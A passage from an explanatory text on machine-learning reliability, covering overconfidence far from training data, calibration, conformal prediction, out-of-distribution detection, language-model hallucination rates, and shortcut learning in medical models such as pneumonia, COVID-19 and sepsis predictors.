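A softmax classifier's confidence depends only on the differences between its class scores. With two classes whose scores differ by *d*, the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The formula does not measure how close the input is to the training data.

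Suppose a classifier has one input, *a*, and gives the score *a* to one class and −*a* to the other, so that the scores differ by 2*a*. All its training cases lie between −1 and 1. Its confidence is 0.88 at *a* = 1, the edge of the training data, and rises to 0.99995 at *a* = 5, far outside that range.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that classifiers made of rectified linear units generally behave this way. If almost any input *x* is multiplied by a growing number α, the confidence in some class approaches 1:

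$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The theorem's only condition is that no two classes have identical weights on the inputs within any of the network's linear regions. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak requirement that ordinary training will almost always satisfy. The words "almost any" exclude the rare directions in which two classes tie for the highest score.

The proof moves the input outwards along a straight line. A network has a finite number of linear regions, and each is convex, so a line that leaves a region can never re-enter it and must eventually stay in one region. From then on every score is a linear function of α, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows as the input moves further out, and softmax converts this growing gap into a probability close to 1 for the leading class.

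A common correction called temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant *T* before applying softmax, but confidence still approaches 1 as *a* grows. With *T* = 2, the confidence at *a* = 5 falls to 0.993, but at *a* = 10 it is 0.99995 again. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could remove the problem entirely.

Some transparent models have the same fault. Logistic regression is the simplest case of the theorem, because it has a single linear region. If such a model has learned that the risk of a disease rises with blood pressure, and a nurse types 1,200 instead of 120, it will give the patient a probability of disease close to 1. Someone who reads the formula can predict this error and set a limit on the input. A hospital could set the same limit for a neural network without understanding how the network works, but limits on single inputs don't catch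 an unusual combination of ordinary values.

By contrast, a random forest's confidence is usually the share of its trees that vote for the answer, and each tree compares inputs with fixed thresholds. Once blood pressure is above the highest blood pressure threshold in any of the trees, raising it further changes no votes. If 70 of 100 trees vote for the disease at that point, the forest's confidence stays at 70 per cent for any higher value, and if all 100 do, it stays at 100 per cent.

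Hein and colleagues also examined radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance from the input to each training case. Far from the data, all the scores shrink towards zero, so a network with ten classes gives each a probability of about 10 per cent. Forests and radial basis function networks can be as hard to interpret as other large models, so opacity alone doesn't explain why confidence grows with distance in some models.

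The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. To test whether the effect still mattered, Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until the network was 99.9 per cent confident in one of its classes. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95 per cent confident on at least 98.7 per cent of the images.

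They also tried to correct the fault in training by adding noise images to the data, searching near each one for the variant that made the network most confident, and penalising confidence on that variant. One network classified CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Its average confidence on noise fell from 82.5 per cent to 10 per cent, the lowest possible with ten classes, and its test error did not rise. The training also lowered its confidence on house numbers, from 80 to 26 per cent, but its confidence on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs with other classes, stayed at 76 per cent. A user is probably least likely to catch inputs like these, which look familiar but belong to none of the classes.

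### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence, 90 per cent should be correct, and the same should hold at every other confidence level.

A calibrated model can still be badly overconfident on outliers, because calibration averages over all the cases that receive the same confidence. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90 per cent confidence, 980 on ordinary cases and 20 on outliers. If it is right on 896 ordinary cases and 4 outliers, it is right 900 times and perfectly calibrated at that level, but it is right on only 20 per cent of the outliers.

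Calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training language models to report their confidence, found a conflict between calibration and this ability to discriminate. On SimpleQA, a set of questions unlike the mathematics problems in the training data, a rival method was better calibrated, but the paper's own method was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

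A model that is well calibrated on its test data can become poorly calibrated when the data distribution shifts. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Ovadia and colleagues, who found that calibration gets worse under a shift even where the model keeps some of its accuracy. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

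*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that analyse satellite images. Under heavy artificial cloud, one model had a calibration error of 0.400. Temperature scaling left it at 0.403, because the researchers had chosen the temperature using clear images, as developers must when they have no cloudy ones. Replacing the model's final stage with one designed to represent uncertainty roughly halved its overconfidence under heavy cloud, but tripled its calibration error on clear images.

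Newer models are often better calibrated when the data shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image classifiers tend to be underconfident on familiar data and that their calibration often improves under a shift. It also found that shifts generally raise confidence relative to accuracy in both old and new models. Because the newer models start out underconfident, this rise partly corrects them, though in some cases it leaves them slightly overconfident. The better calibration helps users, but it doesn't mean the models detect that the data have changed.

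### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error with a mathematical guarantee to any model, transparent or opaque. For a model that predicts a number, the simplest version works as follows:

1. Take *n* cases with known answers that played no part in training.
2. Record the size of the model's error on each one.
3. Sort the errors and take the *k*-th smallest, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the acceptable failure rate.
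4. Add a margin of that size on both sides of every new prediction.

With 99 cases and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. If a new case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks when ranked with the other 99, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. If it is, the true value lies within the margin.

The guarantee, called coverage, is again an average. It can hold for 94 per cent of the common cases, which make up 95 per cent of the total, and for only 14 per cent of the rest:

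$$0.95 \times 0.94 + 0.05 \times 0.14 = 0.90$$

Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual case from finite data without assumptions about the distribution. Their method improves coverage where a classifier is confidently wrong.

When the model is a classifier, conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels instead of a margin. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) applied it to photographs of seven skin conditions. Overall, the sets contained the correct label as often as guaranteed, but they did so more often than that for ordinary moles and less often for all the other conditions, including melanoma. The guarantee also failed on tissue images from clinics that had supplied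 no training data, until the researchers recalibrated the method with 1,000 images from those clinics.

A coverage guarantee may be of little use when there are only two possible diagnoses. As Mehrtens and colleagues point out, a method can reach 90 per cent coverage by returning "benign or malignant" for 90 per cent of patients and a single, wrong diagnosis for the other 10 per cent.

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease develops. Before looking at the results, they chose the high-risk group for each of several attributes, such as genes or severity of symptoms. Overall coverage reached the intended level, but standard methods fell short of it for the high-risk group in 57 of 68 combinations of patient group, forecasting model and target.

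They traced the shortfall to two causes. One is that the model makes larger errors on some groups, so a margin based on all patients is too narrow for those groups. Coverage was 82.5 per cent for patients with the most severe symptoms on one scale, against a target of 90 per cent. More data from the whole population would not close this gap.

Rarity, the other cause, limits how well each group can be calibrated separately. If a group has five calibration patients, its data can justify no margin wider than the largest of their five errors. A sixth patient has a one-in-six chance of a larger error, so coverage is only 83 per cent. For people with two copies of a high-risk gene variant, separate calibration reduced coverage from 86.7 to 55.6 per cent.

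Zhong and colleagues' repair calibrates each group separately, but reuses the data so that more patients count and keeps the margin from becoming too small. It raised coverage to 90 per cent for the patients with severe symptoms, but made the margins about twice as wide. Using it doesn't require knowing how the model works, but somebody has to name the groups in advance.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

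Another approach is to have a separate detector check each input and block any that are too unlike the training data. A natural choice is a generative model, which learns the probability density of the training inputs. Developers would set a density threshold and reject any input below it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a generative model can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than the images it was trained on. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. The average was 3.39 for the training images, 3.46 for new images from the same collection and 2.39 for the house numbers.

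Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap of about 1.07 bits per dimension between the house numbers and the new CIFAR-10 images adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigned a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 image. The same reversal occurred with two other kinds of generative model and several other pairs of image collections. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

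Strangely, such a model never generates house numbers. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains this by the difference between density and probability. Suppose a model spreads 99.9 per cent of its probability evenly over an interval of length 1 and the other 0.1 per cent over a separate interval of length one millionth. The density is 0.999 in the long interval and 1,000 in the tiny one. A detector based on density will score an input from the tiny interval higher, although the model would generate such an input only once in a thousand attempts.

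Simple images can occupy regions like the tiny interval because they vary in fewer ways than complex ones. Kamkari and colleagues therefore estimate the number of independent directions in which an image can vary while staying where the model assigns high likelihood. Their detector accepts an input only if both this number and the density are high. It matched or beat the best methods that use the same generative models.

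Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an equation that holds for any model. Let *P* be the source of the training images, *Q* a foreign source and *M* the model's distribution. The average advantage of training images over foreign ones, in log density, is

$$D(Q \,\Vert\, M) - D(P \,\Vert\, M) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

where *D* measures how far a source is from the model's distribution and *H* is entropy, a measure of how varied the images are. If the model fits its training images well, the second term is close to zero. The total can still be negative when the foreign images are much less varied than the training images, so a better fit doesn't solve the problem.

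Kim and Yoon's remedy adds noise to each image before measuring its density, with more noise for images less similar to a stored set of training images. This put the densities in the expected order for ten pairs of collections. It worked about as well when the generative model was given only the noise, without the image, which suggests that the comparison with stored images accounts for most of the improvement.

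Other detectors flag an input when the classifier's confidence is low or when its internal values are far from those for the training cases. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither test measures whether an input is foreign. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs will be unsure about a blurred photograph that could show either animal, even though the photograph isn't foreign, and may confidently label a fox as a dog. The classifier's internal values may also fail to reflect how a foreign input differs from the training cases, as with subtle differences between X-ray machines. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and training on examples of foreign inputs did not remove these problems.

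### Why language models guess

When language models don't know a fact, they often invent an answer that reads just like a true one. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper traces such answers, called hallucinations, to both stages of training.

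In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model cannot work them out if it hasn't read them. According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, if 20 per cent of the birthday statements in a text sample are about people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20 per cent of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday is not in the sample. A model that imitates the source will make statements about these people too and will have to invent the dates.

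Kalai and colleagues proved that, for facts without a pattern, the error rate after pretraining is, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, no lower than

$$s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact occurs once, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples and δ is a measure of miscalibration. With *s* = 0.2, 364 possible wrong dates per person, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18 per cent.

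Pretraining keeps miscalibration (δ) small, because a miscalibrated model could usually lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. A well-calibrated pretrained model can still give false answers. For example, it may correctly treat all 365 dates as equally likely but have to output one of them. The proof doesn't depend on the architecture, so the result would apply equally to a transparent model that learned to imitate the same text.

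The theory simplifies what counts as a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact was any statement that the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate if it made a true statement that is not in Wikipedia. The 2025 version also covers ordinary falsehoods, but it assumes that the training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues expect the falsehoods in real training text to raise error rates.

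A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it declined all other questions. Developers could teach language models to decline during post-training, the second stage of training, and a model's internal values partly predict whether its answer will be right. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers only as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a developer who wants a high ranking has a reason to let the model guess.

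*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points, a correct one earns 1, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is 80 per cent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should decline. If it is 95 per cent sure, it can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points and should answer. The paper recommends adding this rule to established benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

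### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm's page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

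The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than, for example, declining to answer, when it does not answer correctly. It leaves out the questions that the model gets right, so a model with a lower rate can still give more false answers. A model that answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50 per cent is wrong on 10 per cent of all questions. One that answers 30 per cent correctly and has a rate of 20 per cent is wrong on 14 per cent.

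When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, it reported that all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Some rates have since fallen sharply. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting, compared with 92 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although accuracy had risen only modestly.

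Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, has a rate of 4 per cent on the current version of the benchmark, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026 after removing questions that had become too easy. The change of version makes the comparison with GPT-6 Astra inexact, but the gap is large. For every 1,000 questions that each model could not answer correctly, GPT-6 Astra would give about 510 false answers and Gemini 4 Argon about 40.

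Both are large neural networks that nobody can follow in detail, so opacity cannot explain the difference. Language models need not guess at a high rate, and developers can evidently correct much of this fault without fully understanding the mechanism. The fall from 92 to 51 per cent between two OpenAI models also supports this.

Refusing more often is easier for a model than knowing more, and even LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, has the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It therefore answers about 12 per cent of all questions incorrectly, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. Users might prefer Fable's wider knowledge if they can check its answers, but otherwise they might accept more refusals in exchange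 for fewer false answers.

The benchmark covers factual questions, and a model that reliably declines the ones it cannot answer may still be overconfident about an unfamiliar X-ray or a storm stronger than any in its training data. Even at an error rate of 4 per cent, the false answers look like the correct ones.

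## Shortcuts that work only in the training data

A model that relies on a shortcut, as the pneumothorax model relied on chest drains, may have an excellent test score and well-calibrated confidence, because developers measure both on data where the shortcut still works.

### Two expected losses

Let *P*(*x*, *y*) be the probability of meeting input *x* with correct answer *y* in the training distribution, and *Q*(*x*, *y*) the probability of meeting the same case where people use the model. A model *f* then has two expected losses:

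$$R_P(f)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big), \qquad R_Q(f)=\sum_{x,y}Q(x,y)\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big)$$

A test set drawn from the training distribution estimates *R*_P, but users care about *R*_Q. A low value of the first limits the second only if *P* and *Q* are not too different. For example, if no case is more than *W* times as probable in use as in training, then

$$R_Q(f) \le W \times R_P(f)$$

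With *W* = 3 and a test error of 2 per cent, the error in use is at most 6 per cent. At the specialist clinic described earlier, however, the share of patients with a rare condition rose from 1 to 40 per cent, so *W* is 40. A test error of 5.25 per cent gives a limit of 210 per cent, which is useless.

If some cases that arise in use have zero probability in training, there is no limit. Suppose a hospital buys a type of scanner that none of the training hospitals owned. A model could be right on every image from that scanner or wrong on every one, and *R*_P would be the same.

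Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. One can write the probability of a case in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

In a *covariate shift*, the frequencies of the inputs, *P*(*x*), change, but the relation between inputs and outputs does not. For instance, a clinic may start to admit older patients, while any given set of findings still indicates the same diseases. Such a shift can harm most models, because they have learned the relation well only for inputs that were common in training. It would not harm a model that had learned the relation correctly for every input.

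In a *label shift*, the frequencies of the answers, *P*(*y*), change, but each disease looks the same as before. Suppose a pneumonia test is right for 90 per cent of people with the disease and 90 per cent of people without it. At a hospital where 34 per cent of patients have pneumonia, a patient who tests positive has an 82 per cent chance of having it. Where only 1 per cent of patients have pneumonia, that chance is 8 per cent. A developer who knows both rates can correct a model's probabilities with Bayes' rule, without knowing how the model works.

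In a *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes in a way that cannot be worked out from the rates alone. If two hospitals define sepsis differently, the same patient record can have a different correct answer at each, and no amount of data from one hospital will show how the other defines sepsis.

### Why training favours shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Because the network had learned these positions, it did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when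 the shapes appeared elsewhere.

At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data makes shape a better rule than the others, although people regard it as the obvious answer. The network did generalise, but it used a different property from the one its developers intended.

Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

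The training procedure encourages shortcuts. Once a network can separate the classes using a simple feature, learning other features does little to reduce the usual classification loss. The standard training algorithms also tend to find simple functions first. A larger data set seldom helps, because if most photographs of cows show grass, most of a million more from the same source will too.

A network can rely on a shortcut even when another feature is a better predictor. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated data with two features, both mixed into the same 100 input numbers. One matched the correct class in 90 per cent of cases and the other in only 85 per cent, but the second feature's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the stronger signal more than the best possible classifier would, and this bias was greater in deeper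 networks. In an image test, a network relied more on the colour of a large circle than on that of a small square, although the square's colour was more predictive.

Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of rectified linear units introduced it. In this case, the nonlinearity that makes networks hard to interpret also makes them more prone to the bias. A linear model will still use a shortcut, though, when it is the most predictive feature in the data.

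### A mark on the scan

Suppose half the patients in a collection of scans have a disease. A scanner mark matches the diagnosis in 90 per cent of the images, perhaps because the ward for the sickest patients has its own machine. The true sign of the disease matches the diagnosis in 80 per cent, and the two cues' errors are independent.

Only the mark indicates the correct diagnosis in 18 per cent of the images, and only the sign does in 8 per cent. The most accurate rule for these data therefore follows the mark and ignores the sign. At a second hospital, the mark is unrelated to the diagnosis. The table shows how the rule performs at each hospital.

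| | Mark and sign agree | Mark and sign disagree | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital: share of images | 74% | 26% | 100% |
| First hospital: accuracy | 97% | 69% | 90% |
| Second hospital: share of images | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Second hospital: accuracy | 80% | 20% | 50% |

A model whose probabilities were perfectly calibrated at the first hospital would still give predictions with 97 and 69 per cent confidence at the second, where those predictions would be right 80 and 20 per cent of the time, respectively. A model that used only the true sign would be right 80 per cent of the time at both hospitals.

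If the developer splits the first hospital's images at random, the mark agrees with the diagnosis in about 90 per cent of the images in each half. The model that follows the mark therefore scores 90 per cent on the test and the one that follows the sign scores 80 per cent, so the developer will choose the wrong model. A bigger test set would not help, because it would only measure accuracy at the first hospital more precisely. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points with 1,000 test images and about 0.2 with 100,000.

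### Pneumonia across hospitals

Something similar happened with chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana.

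A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the higher figure came from the difference in pneumonia rates between the two sources. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient reached 0.861.

The network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. A network trained only on Mount Sinai data had reached 0.802 there, and one trained only on NIH data had reached 0.750 there. Training on both therefore barely helped the network separate sick from healthy patients in the same hospital.

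Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the source of an image, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the token was not essential. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent confidence.

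To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every collection had an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, but the rate at each hospital varied between collections.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
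| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on the internal test when the hospital more strongly predicted the diagnosis, but its AUC in Indiana was lower with every unequal collection than with the balanced one. A developer choosing by the internal test would have picked the network that did worst in Indiana.

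The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The lowest figure, 0.641, has a 95 per cent interval of 0.552 to 0.730. Networks trained on a single hospital's images did worse at the other large hospital, but in Indiana they did about as well as at the original hospital, within the margin of error.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive images from one collection and their negatives from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model. Its positive images were 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and its negatives came from the same NIH collection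 of 112,120 images that Zech and colleagues had used.

The model did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Valencian images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. These models also did well on Valencian images but poorly on images from the original collections.

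Poor performance elsewhere could have had other causes, and the researchers checked two of them. The positive images taken from publications probably showed unusually clear signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs might look normal. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Nor was the size of the network to blame, since a smaller network and a logistic regression lost as much. (The logistic regression used features computed by a large network, so it wasn't a readable model.)

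To find out what the models relied on, the researchers mapped the most influential pixels, which often included the left and right markers. They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided those for the positive image by about 280. Both changes were far larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the odds.

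DeGrave thought hospitals had rarely or never used such models to treat patients, according to the Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington.

### A sepsis model in use

The Epic Sepsis Model warns doctors about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was already running in hundreds of US hospitals when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), an independent test of its scores for 38,455 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than its developer, Epic Systems, had reported. According to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model detected only 33 per cent of sepsis cases and 12 per cent of its alerts were right.

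Part of the gap came from a difference in definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. A team member quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts. This is a concept shift, and it could have lowered the score even if the patients had been identical.

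The model also seems to have used a shortcut. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the model could predict sepsis before doctors had recognised it, after which an alert is of little use. Its AUC was 0.62 when they included some predictions made after doctors had acted, and 0.47, no better than chance, when they excluded these. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the model was apparently using the tests and treatments that doctors order once they suspect sepsis.

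Doctors everywhere order tests and antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so this shortcut could also work at a new hospital, and comparing hospitals might never have exposed it. Kamran and colleagues found it by grouping the predictions by when the model made them.

This first version of the model was a logistic regression, which is usually readable, but Epic kept it proprietary. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list the use of antibiotics as an input among the likely reasons it performed poorly. As with the chest drains, reading the formula could have exposed the problem before any test.

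The second version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees and is harder to interpret, but works better. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor's first relevant order, the new version's AUC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

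Each health system had first adjusted the new version to its own past patients, so the results do not show how it would perform at a hospital that skipped this step. The alert threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get many false alarms.

### Smaller drops, and molecules that share a core

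Some models perform almost as well in a new place. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, covers six studies published between 2022 and 2025. A model that distinguished COVID-19 from influenza on CT scans had an AUC of 0.91 on internal data and 0.90 on external data. For a commercial prostate cancer detector, the AUCs were 0.95 and 0.91. In a study of brain scans, adding artificial images to the training data raised the external AUC from 0.836 to 0.933, close to the internal AUC of 0.95.

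Six studies are too few to show how common shortcuts are, and developers whose models fail elsewhere may be less likely to publish. But the results show that a network can perform well at new sites while remaining opaque.

Chemists face a similar problem when they predict the properties of molecules. Many molecules in a typical data set share a scaffold, a core of rings to which chemists have attached different side groups. Molecules with the same scaffold often behave alike, partly because they come from the same research project. If each scaffold has ten molecules and a chemist puts a random 80 per cent of all molecules in the training data, the chance that a test molecule shares its scaffold with none of the training molecules is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million.

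A model can then do well by recognising the scaffold and predicting the average value for molecules that share it. It may have learned nothing about how molecular structure affects the property, and it will fail on a new family of molecules. Chemists can test for this with a scaffold split, which puts all the molecules with the same scaffold in either the training set or the test set. But two scaffolds may differ by a single atom, so a stricter test groups molecules by overall similarity and keeps each group together.

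*Machine-Learning-Driven Molecular Design and Structure–Property–Performance Relationships in Pharmaceutical Chemistry* (Kabdraisova, Umbetova and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 studies. It lists leakage between training and test data among the field's key limitations, along with the gap between computed predictions and later laboratory tests. Testing newly made molecules in the laboratory serves the same purpose in chemistry as trying a model at another hospital does in medicine.

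### What tests from outside require

External validation means testing a model on data from a source that supplied none of its training cases. It can reveal a shortcut even if researchers don't know which one the model uses, but they need labelled cases from a place where the shortcut fails. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well in both of their data sets. If either is related to the diagnosis in both places, a model could use it as a shortcut and still pass the external test.

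A grouped split imitates external validation with data the developer already has. The developer holds back one hospital's data, trains on the rest, tests on the data held back, and repeats this for each hospital. This requires someone to have recorded the groups and chosen the right kind. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency department X-rays without error. The two departments had different pneumonia rates, so a model could use the department as a shortcut even within one hospital, and a split by hospital would leave that shortcut in place.

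A grouped split was impossible with the early COVID-19 collections because all the positive images came from one source. Holding that source back would have left no positive images for training. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases.

Researchers can also alter an input and see whether the answer changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. This gives more direct evidence about a particular cue than the other outside tests, but somebody must already suspect that cue. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a related check on the data, which uses a network that responds to one property, such as an image's contrast or sharpness. If the network can separate the positive cases from the negative ones,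 that property is a potential shortcut. Both contrast and sharpness were shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

A less specific test is to withhold information that a model should need and see whether the task can still be done. The tester doesn't have to identify the shortcut, only the information the task should require. Geirhos and colleagues mention programs that could answer questions about a film without seeing it. Zech and colleagues' rule that ignored the X-rays is also a test of this kind, and its AUC of 0.861 showed how much of the network's score could be reached without any information about the patients' lungs.

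Researchers often don't suspect a shortcut until late. The emergency department at Mount Sinai used scanners from a different manufacturer, and its files were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand, after their network had separated the departments perfectly.

Many developers skip even the tests that don't require them to suspect a particular shortcut. Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), in *Stop comparing spells*, cite analyses showing that US regulators have cleared many medical devices based on past data from a single site. They also note that a simple regression can be readable and still rely on spurious predictors. Readability helps less when the inputs are pixels, because a reader who knows every weight may still not recognise the mark on the scan. Some researchers therefore look for shortcuts inside the network.

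## When test scores fail to predict behaviour on new data

When a shortcut predicts the training data better than the true sign of a disease does, a model is more likely to learn the shortcut. The right rule and several wrong ones can also fit the training and test data equally well, which researchers call underspecification. The model can then fail on new data because nothing in the training favours the right rule.

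### Many rules for the same data

Suppose a warehouse has one thermometer inside and one outside, and a developer wants to predict the temperature of the goods. The building has no heating, so in every training case the inside reading *x*₁, the outside reading *x*₂ and the temperature of the goods are equal. Every model of the form

$$f(x_1, x_2) = w\,x_1 + (1 - w)\,x_2$$

then has a loss of zero, whatever the value of *w*. The readings are equal in the test data too, so every one of these models also passes the test perfectly.

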